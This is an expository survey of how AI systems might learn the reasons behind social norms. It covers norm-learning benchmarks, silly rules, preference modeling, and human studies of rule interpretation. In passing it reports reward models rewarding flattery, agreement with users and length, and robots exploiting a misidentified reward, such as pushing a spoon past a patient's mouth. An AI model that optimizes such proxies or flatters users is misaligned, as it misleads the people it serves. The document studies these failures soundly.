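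In words, the formula for the consent task would require the robot to give care once the patient consents, stop when the patient withdraws consent, and give no more until the patient consents again. This is much clearer than a table of rewards, but it fits more than one reason for requiring consent. Suppose the patient agrees to a wash, then becomes delirious and starts pushing the robot away without giving the signal for consent or for withdrawal. The formula still requires the robot to keep washing. The robot should probably stop if consent is there to protect the patient's control over their own body, but the earlier yes might be enough for a hospital that only wants to avoid complaints.

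Writing norms down doesn't supply the reasons for them either. In one of the 2017 paper's own examples, a robot on a grid must keep away from a square that is "for some reason immoral" to enter. The formula includes the prohibition but not the programmers' reason for it. Explicit norms do help a robot justify its actions. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts agents that can cite a norm, even when two norms conflict, with agents that represent only choices of action. But a librarian can justify shushing a reader by citing the rule against talking without giving any reason for the rule itself.

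A system can also learn norms from what people say. The system in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) takes a sentence such as "You should not eat in the library" and extracts a judgment about a kind of behavior in a certain context, which is again a rule.

### Language models as newcomers

A language model, by contrast, can write down a reason as easily as a rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models learn unfamiliar norms. The model controls a newcomer who enters a simulated café, laid out as a grid, with other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm. A red X immediately appears on any agent that breaks it, and the newcomer loses 20 points for a violation, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

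Of the 50 norms, 12 concern where agents may go, 11 how or when they may move, 16 the shape of the queue at the counter, and 11 how agents share space, seats and doors. One norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and a third assigns a door to each shirt color.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down its best guess about the norm as it goes. Its last guess is then fixed. For each norm, it plays three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a pharmacy or a bank, for a total of 300 episodes across all norms. Li and colleagues arranged the goals so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

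| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models' main difficulty was finding the norm. Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was told the rule. The human figure is a limited benchmark because it counts only the best of the about four people who attempted each norm (50 people tried two norms each, from a set of 25).

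A model might succeed by copying whatever everyone else does. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model stayed perfect on six of the eight, so it wasn't simply copying. It did worse on the other two, which forbid leaving by a particular door, and in one of these it mistook the pauses for a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

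The models learned most from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without being punished, but dropped the rule only when it was punished itself. One unpunished move should have been enough to rule this out, because NormGym penalizes every violation immediately, whereas in a real town an act may go unpunished just because nobody was looking. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw others do, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

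Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined choosing permitted moves with judging other agents' moves, and it raised joint success from zero to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes). The model still learned almost nothing from others' behavior, though this may be mostly because it was so small.

All 50 norms are arbitrary by design, so that a model can't succeed by remembering customs from its training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) takes the same approach with 48 norms, such as writing more than 400 words, which language models must infer from a community's interactions. This design is sensible for studying how models learn rules, but the norms have no reasons to find, so the score measures only whether a model recovers the rule. For example, "leave by the left door" has no reason that moving to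 the pharmacy could remove, so the move only tests whether a model can apply the rule in another room.

Li and colleagues introduce NormGym with the example of a new employee in a care home, who must learn, among other things, where to walk without disturbing the residents. Suppose the staff avoid a corridor in the afternoon because a resident sleeps beside it, and the resident then moves to another room. An employee who had learned only to avoid the corridor would now take a pointless detour, perhaps past the resident's new door. A benchmark that tests whether systems learn the reasons for norms would need to include changes like this. It would also need sanctions that convey more than a red X does, since a colleague in a care home is likely to whisper that someone is asleep.

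### Rules that seem to have no point

Human societies also have arbitrary norms. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule a "silly rule" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with a dress code, and an "important rule" if it does, as with a speed limit. Their main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire, and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

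An IRL system that assumed the men just wanted good arrows might keep the steps that make an arrow fly straight and drop the rest, which would break Awá norms. Sanctions show these are norms and not just habits, because the villagers mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and ethnographers report that he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a reason a group might have such rules. People rely on bystanders to punish serious offenses but rarely see whether they would, and silly rules give everyone more chances to find out. In their simulations, groups of 100 agents lost confidence in their neighbors' willingness to punish, although 60 percent were willing. When 90 percent of interactions concerned silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules tended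 to lose more members before they stabilized. When most agents were unwilling to punish, so that membership was no longer worthwhile, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. These benefits appeared only if upholding the silly rules put little burden on agents.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit, which is practice. Their agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, including one whose poison took 100 steps to act. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In other runs it was taboo, so eating it visibly marked an agent, and other agents earned points for punishing those who were marked. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made the agents better at avoiding the poisonous one. It also raised the group's total reward, but only in the middle of training.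 A 2022 paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey norms in general.

A taboo against eating a poisonous berry looks the same from outside as a taboo against eating a harmless one, because in both cases agents avoid the berry and punish those who eat it. An observer who assumes that every taboo protects people from something would wrongly infer that the harmless berry is dangerous, and might lift the taboo after laboratory tests found no danger.

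Norm learners can even create such rules by themselves. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three agents started with little belief in any norm, tried out possible rules and watched one another. They converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Those purposeless norms had no deeper reason to recover, because they arose when each agent mistook the others' behavior for obedience to existing norms.

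These simulations show that pointless rules can be useful to a group, but not that real ones exist for that reason. "Silly" describes how a rule looks to an outsider counting material benefits, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the rules are not silly to the people who follow them. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and cooking and making fire with masculinity and divinity. So a rule without a practical use can still have a rationale, and the Awá need not have thought of its function in the theory, which is to show who will punish violations. The theory may explain why groups have such rules, but it doesn't explain why the feathers have to be dark.

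Based on their results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that treats all enforced rules as equally important will make bad choices when it can't follow them all. They recommend that it compromise on the silly ones. It is right to break a dress code during a fire. But a group may care more about a sacred rule than a practical one, and a system that ranked rules by their material benefits would then break the rule the group cares about more.

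### Following rules without understanding them

People follow many useful rules without knowing why they work. Köster and colleagues describe Latin American groups who add a handful of ash when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally can't explain the practice except as a tradition, but it still protects them. In the berry simulation, too, the taboo contains the information about the poison, so the agents only have to obey it. On this view, an AI system that reliably learned people's rules would do most of what they want, and its ignorance of the reasons would be no worse than theirs.

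This reply has some force because most days resemble earlier ones, but it is weaker when something changes. If a family runs out of ash, limestone will work instead, but the rule doesn't mention limestone, and a cook who knows only the rule can't tell it from any other white powder. The cook can at least ask the neighbors or argue with them about what the tradition allows, while a system that has learned only the rule has nothing to contribute to that argument.

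Arnold and Scheutz's later article, *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, extends their earlier criticism to both logic-based and data-driven systems. They argue that neither kind has dealt with the spirit of a norm, which a rigid reading of the rule often misses, and that a learner needs common-sense inference as well as data. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest an approach taken from research on people, in which an agent follows learned rules in familiar situations, adjusts them in new ones, and negotiates new rules when that is worth the effort.

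*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating rules as stored results of an agreement that the people affected would reach, so that a system can adjust the rules by returning to that imagined agreement when circumstances change. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer apply once the emergency is over. This gives the system something like a reason to work from, and it probably suits road signs, whose purpose is easy to guess. But the reason comes from the theory, not from the people who hold the norm. A system using this approach might well conclude that busy Awá hunters would agree to stop smoking the feathers.

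## What do preference comparisons reveal about reasons?

A system could also use the hunters' own choices instead of simulating what they would agree to. If it offered an Awá man two arrows, one with dark feathers and one with bright, he would presumably pick the dark one. After enough pairs it could predict his choices well, but it would have no information about spirits or ancestors. Preference modeling collects such choices in bulk, usually between two chatbot answers. The resulting labels show which answer people prefer "but not why" (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026).

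### From choices to scores

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. The preference model, usually a neural network, gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when A scores 2 points more. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

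Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Answer A gives a time of six minutes and includes a paragraph explaining that the white sets before the yolk. Answer B is only "Twelve minutes." The rater picks A, which is both more accurate and longer. Here are three ways to score the answers.

| Points for accuracy | Points for length | Chance that A beats B | Chance that a short, accurate answer beats a long, wrong one |
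|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A thousand more pairs like the first would not distinguish these rules, just as a hundred ordinary detours did not distinguish the reasons for avoiding the lawn. A pair that sets "Six minutes" against a long paragraph defending twelve is a contrast case. If the rater picks "Six minutes", the odds of the first rule over the second increase about sevenfold.

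That would show which property of the answer affects the choice, but the property isn't quite the reason for the choice. The rater may value accuracy because wrong answers cause problems for people, or because the instructions said to check the facts.

### Robots that learned the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when a model relies on features that merely accompany what people care about. Their three simulated robot tasks were reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. A program with a known reward function supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew what determined every label. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on new ones, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

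| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon backward, which usually brought it closer to the mouth. But the reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved it toward the back of the patient's head. The new comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the old ones, so the accuracy test did not expose the mistake.

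In another experiment, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the robot's sensor data. A robot with the true reward still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the task didn't require this information, but the reward model needed it to learn what the preferences were about. When the reward model lacked it, the resulting robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the model had it.

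Adding a ready-made feature for "scratched" to the reward model greatly improved the scratching robot's performance. The model's inputs already contained all the information needed to derive this feature, but the model had not learned it.

These experiments used small networks trained on artificial preferences, so we can't infer from them how often today's preference models make such mistakes. They do show that a model can predict choices very accurately and still be a poor guide to what someone wants.

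### Length, flattery and confidence

Preference models for chatbots have similar problems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created contrasting pairs of answers by having a language model exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while leaving the rest much the same. Preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4 percent of the pairs. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with the judges' choices (-0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36).

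The training data may partly explain the disagreement. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer used it, and the list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was a list. A model could turn such tendencies into general rules. However, the people who judged the rewritten answers were not the original raters, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two groups.

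Developers have known about the bias toward long answers for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. The oldest favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one if the correct one was long-winded. The models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

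The same researchers tested questions where a model preferred the right answer when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by subtracting a corresponding direction from a model's internal activity. This didn't work well for agreement, because making a model favor agreement less when users were mistaken also made it favor agreement less when they were right. No fixed number of points for agreement can be correct, since agreement is a good sign when the user is right and a bad sign when the user is wrong.

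Length raises a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. Someone asking for the history of a treaty may want several pages, but someone asking a question while frying an egg does not. A developer who knew that raters wanted completeness could tell these cases apart. The paper also argues that correcting one feature can push a chatbot's training toward others that accompany it, and that flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely substitutes for length.

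### The last apple

So far, the difficulty has been choosing the right features to score. Amartya Sen, who gave the earlier example of the polite guest and the cake, objected to reading preferences from choices at all. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

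Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and takes nothing out of politeness. If there had been two apples, the same guest would have taken one.

| What is available | What the guest chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apple 1 | Nothing |
| Nothing, apple 1, apple 2 | Apple 1 |

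These choices violate a standard condition, contraction consistency (or condition α). It requires that if someone chooses an option from a larger menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest chooses apple 1 from the larger menu but refuses it from the smaller one. As with the cake, no single ranking can produce both choices.

With pairwise comparisons, a developer might not notice the inconsistency. If researchers only let the guest choose between one apple and nothing, the guest always declines because the apple is always the last one. A preference model would learn that the guest dislikes apples, and a robot waiter that used it would never offer one, even from a full basket. Describing the basket in the prompt would help, but someone would first have to realize that the basket might matter.

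Describing the options differently restores consistency here too, if "taking nothing" ranks below "taking an apple and leaving one" but above "taking the last apple". But the original record of choices doesn't show that "last" is the relevant description. The guest might only take fruit from well-stocked baskets because it is more likely to be fresh. An observer must already know the norm, or guess it, to choose the right description.

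Bossert and Suzumura offer another solution, which keeps the same options but adds a list of forbidden combinations of menu and option. The guest chooses the best permitted option. The guest prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm forbids taking the last one. This usefully separates the guest's taste for apples from the norm. If the host says "Please finish them", the prohibition no longer applies, but the guest's taste for apples is unchanged.

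But the theory requires the norm to be given in advance and places almost no restrictions on what it can be. An observer who could list any options as forbidden could forbid whatever people didn't choose, and every possible pattern of choices would then count as rational.

The same kind of inconsistency can arise without a rule of politeness. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the visitor believes about the host. So when choices violate the condition, an observer learns that the description omits something, which may be a norm or a belief.

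### Preferences as a summary

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of criticism to AI. It calls preference a "thin" concept because a preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons, using "thick" concepts such as honesty, humor and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. An AI system that doesn't know why people prefer some options is therefore unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

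The strongest defense of using preferences is that they are meant to be a summary. A complete list of a person's comparisons would be too long to use and would offer little guidance about options not on it. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, is compact and applies to new options too. It can also include people's values. If its inputs are honesty and helpfulness instead of word counts, its weights show how much each value matters, and the complaint that preferences are too thin looks like a complaint about badly chosen inputs.

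Tan and colleagues accept much of this but argue that it isn't enough. Judging whether an answer is helpful involves working out what the other person is trying to do, so helpfulness isn't a visible property of the answer. A single score also assumes that people can always weigh one value against another. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. Even when people do make such trade-offs, the weights don't include the justification for them.

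The missing justification matters most in new situations. Suppose a rater prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one when a beginner shares a bad poem. A summary of that preference might give kindness 2 points and frankness 1. The next user is about to pay a printer for 500 copies of the same poem. If the rater chose gentleness because criticism would have done no good, they will probably want frankness now, but the summary still scores the gentle answer higher. A designer can add a feature for whether the writer can still act on criticism, just as "last" can be added to the description of the apple. The defense therefore works well for choices like those already summarized, but less well when the reason for a trade-off no longer applies.

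Tan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. They doubt that choices alone would reveal all this and suggest drawing on language models, which learn from text how people use words like "helpful".

### Raters who judge by different criteria

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters, which hides the reasons further. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a thorough one. A Bradley-Terry model scores the short answer about 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if every rater had only a slight preference for the short answer and chose it 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether the raters disagree or just have weak preferences.

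*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as who the rater is or which criterion they are using. The paper shows that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means how often each option wins against the alternatives on average.

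Say a user asks about the dose of a medicine. A chatbot could refuse, answer with warnings, or answer without them. Sixty raters care most about risk and rank the responses in that order. Forty care most about usefulness and rank the answer with warnings first, the one without warnings second, and the refusal last.

| Answer | Wins against the other two, on average | Wins if nobody writes an answer without warnings |
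|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 60% |
| Answer with warnings | 70% | 40% |
| Answer without warnings | 20% | – |

The model ranks the answer with warnings above the refusal when the data include all three answers, but below it when the third answer is removed. No rater's opinion has changed, and nobody ranked the third answer first. As in Sen's apple example, adding an option reverses the order of the other two, but here the reversal doesn't reflect anybody's norm.

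The method in *Distributional Preference Learning* predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that raters may disagree, but developers can't tell from it what the disagreement is about.

Real datasets contain disagreements of this kind. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that on LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on both could end up nearly indifferent to refusals, which may not be anyone's view.

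Knowing who made each choice recovers some of the hidden context. In another dataset, Community Alignment, raters as a whole strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Using up to 16 of a rater's conversations to adjust for this one difference slightly improved predictions of that rater's other choices, but it didn't show why anyone preferred paragraphs.

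### Putting the criteria into words

Several methods are meant to describe in ordinary language what raters were looking for. Constitutional AI has a language model judge answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by deriving principles from judgments. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program then merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the raters' choices, and keeps the most predictive ones.

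On artificial data made from known rules, such as preferring lemon ice cream to raspberry, the method often recovered principles close to the originals. In a harder test, the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons, so the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 34 percent of the reversed labels without the inferred constitution and 61 percent with it.

The constitutions contain information about the labels, but Findeis and colleagues say that they can't show that raters used these principles, and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Some constitutions included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which probably no rater had consciously followed. A constitution is an observer's summary that predicts the raters' choices, but its plain wording makes it easy to mistake for the raters' own account of their reasons.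 This mistake is a particular risk when the raters come from a particular demographic group, and the researchers warn that people could pick whichever explanation suits their prejudices.

Movva and colleagues automatically describe whole datasets of comparisons. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex data into a small number of active features, on the differences between paired answers. A language model names each feature from examples, and a statistical model estimates how the feature affects choices after accounting for answer length. With about four active features per pair, this method achieved 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

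In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the answers lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The raters' reason was apparently relevance, and "sustainability" was an observer's label for what the losing answers had in common. A preference model that learned to penalize sustainability could mark down a good answer to someone who wants to use less energy. Developers could test whether relevance was the reason by giving the same raters questions about saving energy.

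The automatic description is therefore also an observer's summary, and it can cover only features that differ between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair are equally religious or equally secular, the choices can't show which kind the raters would prefer.

Asking raters to write down why they chose an answer comes closest to obtaining their own reasons. Some Community Alignment raters wrote such explanations, and Movva and colleagues used them to check the automatic features. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3 percent matched at least one of an equal number of randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore often agree with what raters say, although many matches could be due to chance.

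Raters' explanations of their choices are in their own terms, but they may be brief or mistaken. Developers often call these explanations "rationales", though they usually give a rater's motive for a single choice. For example, a rater who writes "it answered my question" has not explained why a group thinks chatbots should answer such questions.

Principles known beforehand can also fail to explain a choice. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the language model Gemma was instructed to compare answers using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages flattery. The researchers then fitted a score made up of named criteria to Gemma's choices and found that the score rewarded flattery. They knew from the constitution that this was a fault, so they could correct it by penalizing flattery. Someone who saw only Gemma's choices could have concluded that it had been instructed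 to favor flattery.

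## How do people infer a norm's reason and apply it to new cases?

Like a machine that learns from behavior, children see what other people choose but not the principles behind their choices. Yet most grow up with a fair idea of what the norms around them are for, and can tell when an unusual case calls for an exception. If they learn this by watching others, behavior must contain more information about reasons than the difficulties described so far suggest, and a machine might be able to extract it. Psychologists have tested several steps of this argument in infants, young children and adults.

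### A lamp and a forehead

In a 2002 paper, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants take account of why an adult does something odd. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. In an earlier study by Andrew Meltzoff, two-thirds of infants had copied the forehead touch a week later, although they could have used their hands. Gergely and colleagues had the woman leave her hands free in front of 13 infants. In front of 14 others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands.

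A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen the woman's hands free used their foreheads (69 percent), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen the blanket (21 percent). Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action makes sense in the circumstances. If the woman's hands are full, wanting the light on is enough to explain why she uses her head. If they are free, she could have used them, so using her head must have some advantage and may be worth copying.

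On this reading, the woman's free hands serve as a contrast case, and infants can use it before they can talk. But they would learn only that using the forehead has some advantage, not what the advantage is. The reason would also explain only how one woman turns on a lamp, which is not a norm.

Moritz Daum's research group later tested whether the blanket had distracted the infants. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, the group gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. About 70 percent then copied the forehead touch even though the woman's hands were occupied. If infants had been reasoning about her hands, a longer look at the blanket should have made them copy less, if anything. Daum said that this ruled out rational thinking as the explanation for selective imitation at that age, which is a little strong, since infants might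 reason in some situations and be distracted in others. But the original result came from only 27 infants, and distraction now explains it at least as well as reasoning does.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that have no use, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. Both species copied the poking when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent, so they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees tended to skip the step, but the children still copied it. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil found in 2007 that children kept copying useless steps even after experimenters had trained them to spot such steps and told them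 not to copy any.

Lyons and colleagues thought that children take whatever an adult does deliberately to be necessary for the result. But children may instead see it as the proper way to do the activity. Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy found some support for this second explanation in 2013. Children objected when a puppet left out the useless step, and they objected more if the adult had presented the whole sequence as a named activity rather than as a way to get a result.

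Over-imitation is a sensible policy for someone surrounded by people who know more, even if it looks foolish when a transparent box shows that some steps do nothing. A child who dropped every step without a visible use would cook maize without the ash that prevents pellagra. Children who copy everything can become competent at their group's cooking without recovering any of the reasons for it from what they saw.

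Children also need very little evidence to conclude that a norm exists. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed three-year-olds unfamiliar actions without using phrases like "should" or "this is how it goes". When the adult performed an action as if it were familiar, rather than as if making it up on the spot, children treated it as something one could do rightly or wrongly, whether or not the adult seemed to be teaching them.

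In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult do something once, even though nothing in the adult's words or behavior indicated one. The children, whom the paper calls "promiscuous normativists", also enforced the norm on others who "broke" it.

The children learn quickly but not especially accurately. The adult had given no sign of a norm, so the children invented one, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learner did with its surplus rules. A child can also object to a puppet's behavior without knowing what the norm is for. These experiments therefore show that children expect norms to be common. That expectation must help them learn real norms quickly, but they already have it when they watch the act, and a learner without it would not infer the same norm from the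 same act.

### What a few examples say about scope

Adults can learn from a few examples how far a rule extends. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and asked them which other acts would break it. They were interested in the difference between a rule against causing something and a wider rule that also forbids letting it continue.

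Suppose a classroom has a rule about toys on the floor. The narrow version forbids only putting a toy there, while the broad version also forbids leaving one there that someone else has dropped. A new pupil hears of three children who broke the rule, each by putting a toy on the floor. Both versions forbid this, so the pupil may seem to have learned nothing about which is right.

But if the broad rule were in force, the examples so far would probably include a child who walked past a toy. Suppose there are 20 ways to break the narrow rule and 40 ways to break the broad one, and each example is drawn at random from the possible violations. Any particular example of putting down a toy then has a probability of 1/20 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the broad one. Each such example doubles the odds of the narrow rule, so three multiply them by eight, and a pupil who began by thinking the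 two rules equally likely would be 89 percent sure of the narrow one. A single example of a child who got into trouble for walking past a toy would rule out the narrow rule.

Statisticians call this the size principle, and Nichols and colleagues found that people's judgments roughly follow it. Participants who saw only examples of people doing something tended to conclude that the rule applied only to actions. Those who also saw an example of someone letting it continue applied the rule to new cases of letting something continue.

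A rule's scope is some evidence of its reason. If a rule forbids putting toys on the floor but not leaving them there, it is less likely to be meant to prevent tripping, since people can trip on a toy either way. It could still be meant to teach children to look after their things or to keep them from being blamed for someone else's mess. The inference also depends on how the examples arise. If the teacher only notices children in the act of putting toys down, the absence of other examples isn't evidence that the rule is narrow. The pupil also has a list of examples labeled "violations", which someone who only watches behavior doesn't have.

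### No vehicles in the park

People who know a rule and its reason still have to decide what to do when the two support different actions. Hart, who imagined the observer of the traffic light, debated this question with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958.

Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. People might argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, but it plainly covers an ordinary car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, and that within this core one can apply a rule without considering what would be good or right. Fuller replied with a case in which local patriots want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbors who think it ugly appeal to the rule. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but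 Fuller thought the rule was obviously not meant for it. In Fuller's view, even the ordinary car is an easy case only because everyone has a purpose in mind, such as the safety of people in the park.

Both appealed to intuitions they assumed a wide audience shared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* points out. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested what intuitions people have. In their first study, a restaurant owner bans dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one customer's dog runs around barking. Each of 272 volunteers judged four of eight incidents. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the thing in question was a dog and whether it bothered customers. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the incidents.

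| What the customer brings | Said the rule was broken | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly behaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| A quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| A guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| A stuffed dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| A robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| A cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| A goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Both the rule's text and its purpose affected people's judgments, but the text had a larger effect. Most people thought the quiet dog broke the rule, although it bothered hardly anyone. Most also thought the robot dog did not break it, although it was about as annoying as a badly behaved dog.

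In their second study, 200 volunteers judged breaches of four rules, including a rule against wearing shoes in a house whose owner wants clean floors. Someone who tries on new shoes there breaks the rule's text without dirtying anything, while someone who walks in barefoot with muddy feet follows the text but dirties the floors. People judged an act a violation 62 percent of the time when it broke only the text and 22 percent of the time when it defeated only the purpose.

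*Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same pattern among 119 people who each made 96 quick judgments about eight rules. They saw a violation in 95 percent of cases that broke both the rule's text and its purpose, 65 percent that broke only the text, 26 percent that broke only the purpose, and 4 percent that broke neither. People also took longer when text and purpose conflicted, typically 2.7 to 3 seconds instead of 2.3. The delay suggests that they considered the purpose even when they sided with the text.

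Neither Hart's view nor Fuller's fully fits these results. A majority would convict the person in clean new shoes, which Fuller's view doesn't predict. But about a third would not, so the plain meaning of "shoes" didn't settle the matter for them.

### When cutting in line is acceptable

Judging that someone broke a rule is different from judging that they did wrong. A driver who speeds to a hospital has broken the speed limit, but most people would not mind. Studies of waiting in line have focused on the second judgment, whether it is all right to break the rule.

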